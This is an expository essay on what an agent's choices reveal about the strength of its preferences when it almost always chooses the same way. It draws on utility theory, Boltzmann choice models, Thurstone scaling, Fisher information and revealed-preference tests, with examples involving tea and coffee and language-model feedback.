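# What an agent's choices reveal about its values when it almost always chooses the same way

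## What a choice can show about values

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often infer what an agent values from what it chooses, whether the agent is a shopper, a robot or a language model. When the agent takes one of several options, the observer concludes that it valued that option at least as highly as the others. The choice alone doesn't show how much more the agent valued that option, and this is hard to infer when the agent almost always chooses the same way.

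Suppose two agents choose between tea and coffee every morning. One slightly prefers tea, while the other loves tea and can barely drink coffee. Both choose tea every time, so after a thousand mornings their records are identical. An observer who has only those records can tell that both agents prefer tea, but not which preference is stronger.

### Order and strength

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. This comparison distinguishes a preference from a judgement that something is good. A utility function represents such comparisons by assigning higher numbers to preferred options.

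The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, explains the simplest kind of utility with a sheet of lined paper. An agent lists her options on the lines, with better ones higher up and equally good ones on the same line. She then gives each line any number she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. These numbers are called ordinal utilities because they show only the order of her preferences. Giving tea 2 and coffee 1 describes the same preference as giving tea 1,000 and coffee 1.

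With cardinal utility, the sizes of the differences between options are meaningful as well as their order. For example, the step from water up to coffee can be nine times the step from coffee up to tea. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so multiplying every utility by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) dates the arrival of this idea to between 1909 and 1944, the same period in which economists were turning to purely ordinal utility.

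Gambles are the standard way to measure strength of preference. Suppose both tea drinkers like water least, and let the utility of water be 0 and of tea be 1. Each agent chooses between coffee for certain and a gamble that yields tea with probability p and water otherwise, and we vary p until the agent is indifferent. If the agent obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the utility of coffee equals p at that point. The agent who slightly prefers tea might be indifferent at p = 0.99, and the one who can barely drink coffee at p = 0.1. "Slightly" now means that the gap in utility between tea and coffee is a hundredth of the gap between tea and water. Strength of preference is always relative to some other gap in utility.

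The method assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy an axiom called independence. Under this axiom, if two gambles differ in only one prize, the agent must rank the gambles in the same order as those prizes. Hausman points out that people sometimes violate the axiom, and that some of the violations look rational. A utility measured with gambles is therefore reliable only to the extent that the axiom holds for the agent.

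### Revealed preference

Economists built most of the theory of consumer choice without cardinal utility. Vilfredo Pareto had argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should keep to comparisons. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, showed that one can number a person's successively better positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and nothing the person does could be evidence for one series over the other.

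Economists lost little by relying on order alone. To predict what a shopper buys, they need her marginal rate of substitution, which is the quantity of one good that would just compensate her for losing a small amount of another. She gains by trading until this rate equals the ratio of the two prices. Any numbers that rank the bundles in her order of preference give the same rate, so the order is enough, provided it covers many combinations of the two goods. This condition matters a good deal for the tea drinkers, because we can work out how much coffee would make up for losing some tea from a ranking of many bundles of the two, but not from a ranking of one cup of each.

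Paul Samuelson (1938), in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, proposed to start from choices themselves, because he thought even the most modern analysis of his day showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". In this approach, which economists call revealed preference, a consumer who picks one bundle when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she picked (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Samuelson's weak axiom adds that she must never reveal the opposite preference. Afriat's theorem of 1967 extends the test to any finite list of purchases. An agent that always chooses tea over coffee satisfies the weak axiom however weak or strong its preference is.

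Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, and it would be absurd to conclude that he prefers death to eloping with her. An observer of a machine faces the same difficulty. There is also an older dispute about whether machines have preferences at all. Some philosophers attribute preferences only to beings with mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists attribute them wherever the best theory of an agent's behaviour requires them. The functionalist view is enough for inferring values from choices, since the observer is looking for numbers to use in explaining and predicting what the system does.

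### Why order is too little for an AI system

People who study AI systems usually want to predict behaviour in new situations, many of which involve risk or a trade-off. The tea drinkers choose differently once either is involved. Suppose each can choose between coffee for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of tea and a 10% chance of water. With the utilities above, the gamble is worth 0.9 to both, so the agent who values coffee at 0.99 takes the coffee, and the agent who values it at 0.1 gambles.

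Trade-offs cause similar trouble in training language models. Developers often fine-tune a model on human comparisons, in which a person marks which of two responses is better, but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training procedure using only this kind of data can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models. In their illustration, one model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, while another makes small improvements on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but it is much worse overall if the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2.

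Counting how often people choose each response does not fix the method, because the frequency does not show how much is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum note that almost 100% of the time, people would pick a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one. They would pick sound medical advice over dangerous advice just as often, though far more depends on that choice.

To address this, they asked labelers how much money they would pay for the better response. Labelers did this for more than 25,000 comparisons, which by their own account took 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with about 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response was preferred. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the kind of number it was tested on. The amounts were also hypothetical,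 since no labeler actually paid. Still, they evidently contain regularities that the preferences alone lack.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

Real agents are seldom perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency can show how strongly they prefer one option to another. An agent that chooses coffee one morning in three and tea on the others probably likes coffee nearly as much as tea. To estimate how much more it likes tea, the observer needs a rule that connects values to choice probabilities.

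Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error to collect reward. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and researchers model the agent as trying to maximize its total reward. When an action has later consequences, its value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the situation it leads to, usually discounted for delay.

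The Boltzmann choice rule, also called softmax, states that an agent facing a menu (the set of options in one decision) picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options on the menu.

The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more often. The table shows the rule applied to a menu of three drinks.

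| Drink | Value | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 33.3% | 50.6% | 99.91% |
| Coffee | 1 | 33.3% | 30.7% | 0.09% |
| Water | 0 | 33.3% | 18.6% | 0.00008% |

Under this rule, the log-odds of two options (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal β times the difference in their values. At β = 0.5, the log-odds of tea over coffee are 0.5, and so are those of coffee over water. An observer who trusts the rule can conclude that coffee is exactly midway in value between tea and water, even without knowing β. The same reasoning holds in principle at β = 7, but choice is then near-deterministic, and a thousand choices would include less than one coffee on average, and almost certainly no water.

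Even unlimited data cannot separate β from the scale of an agent's values, because doubling every value and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. On a two-drink menu, an agent with a slight preference and little randomness in its choices can therefore produce the same record as an agent with a strong preference and more randomness. An observer can compare gaps in value within one agent if β stays constant across its choices, but needs an assumption from outside the data to express a gap in absolute units or compare it with another agent's.

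### What justifies the rule

The oldest argument for the Boltzmann rule comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed an axiom now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing tea and coffee should stay the same whether or not water is also on the menu. Pitis uses a slightly stronger version, in which the ratio is a function ψ of only the difference in value between the two options. Let d₁ be the difference in value between tea and coffee, and d₂ the difference between coffee and water. The ratio of tea to coffee times the ratio of coffee to water must equal the ratio of tea to water, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better options must also get higher probabilities, the only functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above 0, which give the Boltzmann rule.

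The argument needs at least three options. With two, there is no third ratio to constrain ψ, so many other increasing functions would also fit. This limitation matters because much preference data consists of pairs, including most human feedback on language models. An observer who converts choice frequencies between pairs into values has picked the exponential form for convenience, and a different curve would give different strengths from the same frequencies.

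Another justification assumes that the agent adds random noise to the value of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. If the noise is independent across options and follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random draws, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann. John Yellott showed in 1977 that if there are at least three options and the noise is independent and has the same distribution for each, only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom. Normally distributed noise, an equally natural assumption, gives a somewhat different rule.

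Neither argument explains why an agent that maximises expected utility would randomise at all, since no mixture of actions can beat the best one. Pitis applies expected utility theory only to what the environment does to the agent, and uses Luce's axiom for how the agent selects among its own actions. Pitis also requires that the probability of choosing an action depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Together with the requirement that better options raise both choice probability and menu value, these axioms yield the Boltzmann policy. They also imply that a menu is worth more than the average value of what the agent picks from it. At β = 0.5, the drinks menu is worth 3.36, while the agent's choices average 1.32. At β = 7, the two figures are within about 0.001 of each other. Pitis interprets the difference as the value of being able to choose.

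The proof relies heavily on the added condition, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. The derivation shows only how an agent should choose if it accepts the axioms, so an observer still has to find out whether a given agent chooses that way.

An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule to compute the strength of an agent's preferences assumes that the agent's choices follow that rule. If they don't, the computed strengths can be wrong. In an example from Pitis, a language model can give eleven equally valuable responses, ten of which paraphrase one another. The Boltzmann rule puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases and 9% on the one distinct response. A model that instead split its choices evenly between the two ideas would give the distinct response 50% and each paraphrase 5%. An observer who fitted the Boltzmann rule to that behaviour would wrongly infer that the distinct response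 was worth more. People may not follow the rule either. *The axiomatic foundation of logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) derives the rule, which economists call logit, from a set of axioms and reports that people's choices in typical experiments seem to violate two of them: that relabelling the options makes no difference, and that the relative probabilities of two options don't depend on the utilities of other options.

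### Three questions and two measures of information

An observer may want to know which option an agent prefers, how strongly, and on what terms it would switch. The thousand mornings of tea show which drink the agents prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. To find the terms of a switch, the observer has to offer a different choice, such as tea against coffee plus a sum of money. The sum at which the agent values both equally is its indifference point. This point is easy to find for a near-deterministic agent, because its choice changes abruptly there and a few well-placed offers will locate it. But the sum measures the strength of the preference only if the observer knows how much the agent cares about money.

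Two standard quantities measure how much a choice contributes to such answers. Mutual information is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty, in bits:

I(V; C) = H(V) − H(V | C).

Here V stands for the agent's values, C for its choice, and H for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. H(V) is the uncertainty about the agent's values before the choice, and H(V | C) is the average uncertainty that remains after it. Suppose an observer considers four cases equally likely: the agent slightly prefers tea, strongly prefers tea, slightly prefers coffee, or strongly prefers coffee. The observer then has 2 bits of uncertainty. If the agent always takes its favourite, seeing it choose tea rules out both coffee cases and removes 1 bit. The remaining bit is about the strength of the preference, and seeing more choices between the same two drinks will not reduce it.

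Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down a single unknown number θ, such as the gap in value between two drinks:

F(θ) = average of (d log P(C | θ) / dθ)².

The derivative measures how sharply the probability of the observed choice changes with a small change in θ. With n independent choices, the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least 1 / (n × F(θ)). If θ is the probability of taking tea and its true value is one half, each choice contributes Fisher information of 4, so the standard error after a hundred choices is at least 0.05. The Fisher information is zero where a small change in θ doesn't change any choice probability. This is the case when θ is the strength of a preference for tea and the agent always takes tea.

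## One pair of options offered again and again

Unlike the two tea drinkers, an agent that takes tea 999 mornings in 1,000 sometimes takes coffee. Since the 1920s, psychologists and economists have used such exceptions to measure how far apart two options are in value. The method works well for an agent that wavers fairly often. As the agent becomes more consistent, the number of repetitions needed grows almost exponentially, and a record with no exceptions gives only a minimum for that difference in value.

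### Noise as a unit of measurement

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression on a judge each time she looks at it, and that she prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. If two specimens are far apart in quality, these fluctuations seldom reverse her judgement. If they are close, she reverses it often. The proportion of reversals therefore indicates the distance between them:

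S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the values of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions they make, and r is the correlation between those impressions. The term x₁₂ is the observed proportion of judgements in favour of the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. It is 0 for a proportion of 50%, 1 for 84% and 3.09 for 99.9%.

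A single pair gives one equation with several unknowns. Thurstone calculated that even if r is the same for every pair, the observer needs at least five specimens, which make ten pairs, to solve for all the unknowns. In his simplest case, all the specimens fluctuate independently and by the same amount, which is the unit of measurement. The distance between two specimens is then 1.414 × x₁₂, so a judge who prefers one of them 76% of the time places them one unit apart. Thurstone warned against assuming equal fluctuations without an experimental test.

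Thurstone's scales rested on differences that the observer could barely detect. He wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the law applies ideally to one observer who judges each pair several hundred times. He also noticed that proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are "not equally reliable" as measures of distance, so he weighted each observed proportion p by Z²/(p(1−p)), where Z is the height of the normal curve at the corresponding point. A proportion of 0.99 gets about a ninth of the weight of 0.55, and 0.999 gets about a fifty-sixth.

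Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom about ratios of choice probabilities also leads to a scale. Each option has a positive number v, and the agent chooses it with probability v divided by the sum of the v's for all options on the menu (Yellott, 1977, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*). The probabilities determine these numbers up to a common multiplier. Writing v as exp(β × value) gives the Boltzmann rule.

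For pairs of options, Luce's model (the Boltzmann rule) and Thurstone's simplest case make nearly identical predictions, except when choice is near-deterministic. Let one unit be the gap in value at which an agent picks the better option 76% of the time. If the agent picks it 99.9% of the time, the gap is 4.4 units with Thurstone's normal noise and 6.0 under the Boltzmann rule. At 99.9999%, the gaps are 6.7 and 12 units. An observer can hardly distinguish the two models using data from less consistent choices, and so has little evidence for choosing which one to extrapolate to a near-deterministic agent.

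The economist Gerard Debreu avoided committing to a curve in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). His result concerns utilities u that satisfy a condition which Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, state as follows, where P(a,b) is the probability of choosing a over b:

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) exactly when P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d).

Such utilities require that whenever P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d) as well. Davidson and Marschak call this the quadruple condition, and it follows from rearranging the inequality between the utilities. Debreu proved that the condition is also sufficient if the choice probabilities vary continuously and the set of options has no gaps. The utilities are then unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so they are cardinal.

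The measurement depends on that richness of options. Suppose the agent chooses tea over a third drink exactly as often as it chooses that drink over coffee. The third drink's value is then midway between those of tea and coffee, and the observer can keep halving the intervals by finding more such drinks. If tea and coffee are the only options, no option lies between them, and any two numbers satisfy Debreu's condition as long as tea gets the larger one. The observer can then infer how strongly the agent prefers tea from how often it chooses tea only by assuming a curve that relates the two.

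Debreu's condition also fails for choices that never vary. Suppose an agent always takes tea over coffee, tea over water and coffee over water. Since the first two probabilities are both 1, the gap in value between tea and coffee must equal the gap between tea and water. Coffee and water would then have the same value, although the agent always takes coffee. Davidson and Marschak give the example of a person who always takes 6 cents over 5 and a large sum over nothing. They quote an old rule of psychophysics that equally often noticed differences are equal, "unless noticed always or never", and they assume that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. They had no solution for probabilities of 0 or 1, which are common in practice. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* reports that data on anything from consumer purchases to trade flows almost always include options that nobody chose.

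### How much one choice reveals about the gap

The Boltzmann rule makes it possible to calculate what the observer loses as choices sharpen. Let Δ be the value of tea minus the value of coffee. The agent takes tea with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

When the agent takes tea, the derivative of the log probability of its choice with respect to Δ is β(1−p). When it takes coffee, the derivative is −βp. Squaring each one and weighting it by its probability gives the Fisher information about the gap:

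F(Δ) = p × β²(1−p)² + (1−p) × β²p² = β²p(1−p).

As β rises with the gap fixed, β² grows because a sharper agent responds more strongly to the same difference in value, while p(1−p) shrinks because the agent takes coffee less often. The information is greatest where βΔ × tanh(βΔ/2) = 2, which gives a βΔ of about 2.4 and a p of about 0.92. Well beyond that point, p(1−p) is almost equal to exp(−βΔ), so the information falls roughly as β²exp(−βΔ).

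The observer can estimate the choice frequency p more precisely as the agent chooses more consistently. The Fisher information about p from each choice is 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 1,000 at p = 0.999. But when p is close to 1, a change in the value gap between the options barely changes p, so even a very precise estimate of p is compatible with a wide range of gaps.

An observer who knows β needs at least 100 / ((βΔ)² × p(1−p)) choices to estimate Δ with a standard error of 10% of its value.

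| Probability of tea | Log-odds (βΔ) | Choices needed | Coffees expected among them | Chance of no coffee at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 2,500 | 1,000 | negligible |
| 0.92 | 2.44 | 230 | 18 | negligible |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 480 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2,100 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 520,000 | 0.5 | 59% |

Measuring an agent that chooses nearly at random also takes many choices, because a small gap is hard to detect against so much noise. When an agent almost always chooses tea, nearly all the information comes from the few times it chooses coffee. If it chooses coffee k times, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√k, however many times it chooses tea.

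The last rows understate how many observations are needed, because the formula is a lower bound that estimates approach only when the data include a fair number of exceptions. An observer who watches the sharpest agent make 520,000 choices will more often than not see no coffee. Waiting for about ten coffees is safer, and takes 10,000 choices at p = 0.999 and 10 million at p = 0.999999.

### What an unbroken run proves

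If an agent has chosen tea many times in a row, its probability p of choosing tea is probably higher than 0.6, since a long run would be very unlikely at that value. The usual 95% lower bound on p is the value at which n choices in a row would all be tea 5% of the time. Solving pⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Identical choices | Lower bound on p | Lower bound on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 1.05 |
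| 100 | 0.970 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 5.8 |

Making the run ten times longer raises the lower bound on the log-odds by only about 2.3. The run sets no upper bound, because a larger gap always makes it more likely.

Suppose two agents have the same β, but the first chooses tea with probability of about 0.999 and the second, whose gap is exactly twice as large, with probability of about 0.999999. The weaker preference produces an unbroken run of 1,000 teas 37% of the time and the stronger one 99.9% of the time, so such a run favours the stronger preference by only 2.7 to 1. After 5,000 teas the ratio is about 150 to 1, so a longer run does eventually rule out the weaker preference. But the observer would need an unbroken run of about 5 million teas to get the same odds in favour of three times the original gap over twice the gap.

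Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a choice rule to data, selects the value of Δ that makes the observed choices most probable. It fails when the agent chooses tea every time. The log-likelihood of n teas is −n × log(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which keeps rising towards zero as Δ grows, so no finite gap fits best. Albert and Anderson analysed this failure in 1984 for logistic regression, a common method for predicting outcomes that take one of two values. When some combination of the predictors sorts every outcome correctly, which statisticians call complete separation, the estimates diverge to infinity. Developers who fit rewards to preferences between a language model's responses can get infinite gaps for the same reason.

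Adding more options doesn't necessarily help. In 1957, the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. identified the condition under which a set of pairwise comparisons yields finite best-fitting values under Luce's rule. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, the agent must have chosen some member of each group over some member of the other at least once. With two drinks, it must have chosen each at least once. A perfectly consistent agent fails this condition with any number of drinks, because it has never chosen anything over its favourite.

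Statisticians can get a finite estimate by adding imaginary data. One common correction adds half a choice to each side, which gives an estimated log-odds of 7.6 for 1,000 teas and no coffees, and 9.9 for 10,000 teas. Adding a whole choice to each side gives 6.9 and 9.2. Two people who choose tea every morning for the same number of mornings get the same estimate under the same correction, even if one prefers tea much more strongly. Bayesian methods have a similar weakness. A long run of teas makes small gaps in preference unlikely, but the observer's prior beliefs determine how the probability is spread over the large ones.

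This assumes that the noise is occasionally large enough to overcome any gap. If the noise has a maximum size, an agent whose gap exceeds it always takes tea, and an observer could not distinguish that gap from a larger one even with unlimited data. Yellott calls such models intriguing because they allow probabilities of 0 and 1, but leaves them out because they are awkward to handle. So whether a very large amount of data could reveal how strongly a near-deterministic agent prefers tea depends on the most extreme part of the noise distribution, and the observer has almost no data about that part.

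### Learning the order

Sharp choices are good evidence about order. Suppose an observer considers it equally likely that the agent prefers tea or coffee, and knows that it takes its preferred drink with probability p. One choice then provides

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits of information about which drink it prefers. That is 0.03 bits at p = 0.6, 0.60 at p = 0.92 and 0.99 at p = 0.999. With the noisiest of these agents, the observer needs about 130 choices before the majority points to the right drink 99% of the time. With the sharpest, a single choice is enough.

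However, the order of the two options is only one bit of information. After one choice by the sharpest agent, about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the order remain, so all later choices together can remove at most that much. The agent with p = 0.92 is easier to study. The majority of five choices identifies its favourite more than 99% of the time, and a couple of hundred choices are enough to measure the gap between the options.

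### The scale of utility

The calculation of Fisher information assumed that the observer knew β, but choices reveal only the product βΔ, which is the gap relative to the agent's own noise. The Fisher information about a change that leaves this product the same is zero, whether the agent wavers constantly or never. Yellott proves the equivalent result for Thurstone's model, in which dividing every value and the noise by the noise's standard deviation leaves all the choices unchanged.

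Fred Eggan's master's thesis, which Thurstone describes in *The Measurement of Value*, illustrates the difficulty. Eggan gave several groups of people the same pairs of nationalities. He asked one group which nationality they would rather associate with, another which they would rather have as a fellow student, and another which they would rather have their sister marry. The proportions differed considerably between groups, but the order of the nationalities was essentially the same. Thurstone guessed that the wording had a tremendous effect on the amount of noise. It is equally possible that people cared more about whom their sister married, which made the gaps between nationalities larger. A larger β predicts the same proportions as larger gaps, and the proportions also reflect disagreement between people.

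An observer can still work out the ratio of two gaps if β is the same for every pair, because dividing one pair's log-odds by another's cancels β. Suppose one agent values tea, coffee and water at 2, 1 and 0, so its two gaps are equal. A second agent values them at 2, 1.5 and 0, so the gap between coffee and water is three times the gap between tea and coffee. In principle, an observer can tell the two agents apart at any finite β.

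In practice, the evidence becomes too rare to observe as the agents choose more consistently. At β = 7, the second agent chooses coffee over tea about 3% of the time and the first about 0.09% of the time, so a few hundred choices are usually enough to tell them apart. Measuring both of the first agent's gaps to within 10%, and hence their ratio to within about 14%, takes at least 2,200 choices for each pair at β = 7 and 610,000 at β = 14. At β = 30, the second agent chooses coffee over tea about once in three million choices, and the first about once in ten trillion. Each agent's ratio is the same at every β, but at β = 30 any feasible record would show only that both agents rank tea above coffee and coffee above water.

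### Does frequency measure strength at all?

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent makes fewer exceptions when it cares more. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, deny that choice frequencies measure differences in preference. They point out that the axioms behind Debreu's kind of result mention only probabilities of choice, not how much an agent prefers one thing to another, so calling the resulting numbers strengths is an added interpretation. They also find this interpretation strange because theorists developed these models for agents that have no stable ranking, or that have one but make errors in following it. Neither kind of agent seems likely to have an exact ordering of preference differences.

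The point about axioms shows that a theorem alone cannot establish the interpretation. The point does not settle whether exceptions become rarer as preferences grow stronger, which could vary between agents.

Baccelli and Mongin retell a more damaging counterexample from the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a sophisticated bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. But between the two bicycles he takes the sophisticated one without hesitation. Suppose he chooses the option he slightly favours 55% of the time in each pair with the pony. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds are 0.2 for each of those pairs, so they should be 0.4 for the pair of bicycles, and he should take the sophisticated one only 60% of the time.

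The likely explanation is that the bicycles are easy to compare. They share nearly all their features, so anything that changes how attractive bicycles seem that day affects both equally. Thurstone's full equation accounts for this through the correlation r. If the boy's impressions of the pony are independent of his impressions of the bicycles, but his impressions of the two bicycles have a correlation of 0.99, then values that produce 55% for each pair with the pony produce 99.4% for the bicycles. The difference in value between the bicycles is only twice the difference between the pony and either bicycle.

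*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a broad class of models of this kind. The probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in their utilities divided by a measure of how different the options are. People can therefore choose the same option almost every time either because its utility is much higher, or because its utility is slightly higher and the options are very alike. The second explanation presumably applies to people who always take 6 cents over 5, and to those who almost always prefer a response without a spelling error in Whitfill and Slocum's example.

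An observer can partly test whether this is happening. If frequencies rank the gaps in value, choices must satisfy what Davidson and Marschak call strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if an agent takes A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must take A over C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Savage's boy meets this condition because he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one more often than he makes either of the other choices. A curve that rose from 55% for a gap of one unit to 99% for a gap of two would fit all his choices, although the Boltzmann curve doesn't.

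The boy would violate the condition if the story were changed so that he was evenly split between the pony and the ordinary bicycle but still wavered between the pony and the better bicycle. An even split would mean that the pony and the ordinary bicycle have the same value, so whatever the curve, he would have to take the better bicycle over the pony as often as he takes it over the ordinary one. The models that He and Natenzon study can accommodate him because they imply only a weaker condition, under which the frequency of choosing a over c need not reach the larger of the other two frequencies.

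These tests need frequencies that differ measurably. If an agent chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water every time, it passes strong stochastic transitivity automatically. The observer then cannot tell whether the agent chooses so consistently because it values the drinks very differently, because its choices contain little noise, or because the drinks are easy to compare.

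Baccelli and Mongin defend a source of evidence that does not depend on exceptions. In 1955, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed giving someone who owns a toaster and a waxer a choice between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. If she picks the first trade, she reveals that she values the improvement from toaster to waffle iron more than the one from waxer to blender. Her choice ranks these two gaps in value even if she makes it the same way every time.

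## People who choose consistently: budgets, gambles and response times

If a person always picks the same one of two drinks, watching her repeat the choice reveals little about her values, but she may choose differently when the options change. Economists therefore vary the prices she pays, and decision analysts offer her gambles. Psychologists also time her choices, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other.

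### Budgets

Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend each day on loose tea and ground coffee. One day tea costs $3 an ounce and coffee $4, and the next day the prices are swapped. She buys three ounces of coffee on the first day and three ounces of tea on the second, though each time three ounces of the other would have cost only $9. Nobody who prefers more to less could make both purchases while maximising one fixed utility function.

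Samuelson's weak axiom rules out contradictions between two purchases, and the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) also rules out contradictions across longer chains. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines GARP so that a purchase reveals a strict preference only over bundles that cost less than the one bought. If a chain of purchases reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and so on to Z, GARP does not allow any purchase to reveal a strict preference for Z over A.

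The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best bundle the shopper could afford. GARP is therefore the only testable consequence of utility maximisation for such data. Concavity means, roughly, that adding more of the same goods raises utility by less and less. The function has to be increasing because one that gave every bundle the same utility would fit any purchases.

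The proof constructs the function. It gives each purchase t a utility uₜ and a positive number mₜ, roughly the value to the shopper of one more dollar, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + mₜ × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, both at the prices of purchase t).

Such numbers exist if her purchases satisfy GARP. To find the utility of a bundle she never bought, the observer puts it in place of s and takes the smallest value of the right-hand side over all purchases t.

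To see how much an observer can learn from more prices, take a shopper who always spends half her money on tea and half on coffee. She behaves as if she were maximising ounces of tea times ounces of coffee, but the observer doesn't know this. He wants to know how much extra coffee would make up for losing one of the three ounces of tea she bought on Monday.

| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Money | Tea bought | Coffee bought | Extra coffee needed |
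|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $1 | $6 | 3 | 3 | at least 1 |
| Tuesday | $3 | $1 | $12 | 2 | 6 | 1 to 3 |
| Wednesday | $1.50 | $1 | $7.50 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1 to 3 |
| Thursday | $2.50 | $1 | $10 | 2 | 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Friday | $1.50 | $1 | $7.20 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 to 2 |

On Monday she passed up two ounces of tea and four of coffee, so she needs at least one extra ounce of coffee. On Tuesday she could have repeated Monday's purchase for exactly $12 but took two ounces of tea and six of coffee, so three extra ounces are enough. Thursday's bundle has only two extra ounces, and she preferred it to Wednesday's bundle, which she had preferred to Monday's, so two are enough. On Friday she passed up two ounces of tea and 4.2 of coffee for a bundle that she could have bought on Monday and didn't, so she needs at least 1.2 extra ounces. The true answer is 1.5 ounces, and choices from further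 budgets would narrow the range around it.

We can't infer the sizes of the gaps in utility from these purchases. The inequalities for Monday and Tuesday require only that Tuesday's bundle is worth at least as much as Monday's, and at most 2m more, where m is Monday's value of a dollar and can be any positive number. Different concave functions also fit the whole table, including the square root of the product of tea and coffee, and the logarithm of the same product. For bundles with one, two and four ounces of each drink, the square root gives utilities of 1, 2 and 4, so the second increase is twice the first. The logarithm gives equal increases. Choices from budgets can't distinguish these functions, because both rank all bundles the same way.

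Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give conditions under which any preferences that fit a growing set of choices converge to the agent's true preferences. This result concerns how the agent ranks its options, so even unlimited data would not show how strongly it prefers one to another. *Preference Identification* (2018) warns that the utility functions an observer picks to represent those preferences may not converge at all.

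Passing GARP can also be poor evidence that the shopper has stable preferences. With the $3 and $4 prices above, she contradicts herself only if she spends more than 4/7 of her money on the more expensive drink on both days. If she divided her money at random, this would happen 9 times in 49, so she would pass about 82% of the time. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with the same odds. Adding a third good raises the pass rate to about 95%. They prove that for a fixed number of budgets, the share of possible choices that pass approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying but stay within fixed limits. A violation requires spending skewed towards particular goods, and most ways of dividing money among many goods spread it thinly. An observer who sees only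 a few purchases from a large supermarket therefore learns very little from their consistency.

People who violate GARP often do so only slightly. Afriat's efficiency index measures how far they fall short. It is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear when we count a purchase as preferred only to bundles that cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The shopper who twice bought the more expensive drink scores 9/12, or 0.75. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that even with a perfect score, many utility functions fit the data.

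### Gambles and bisection

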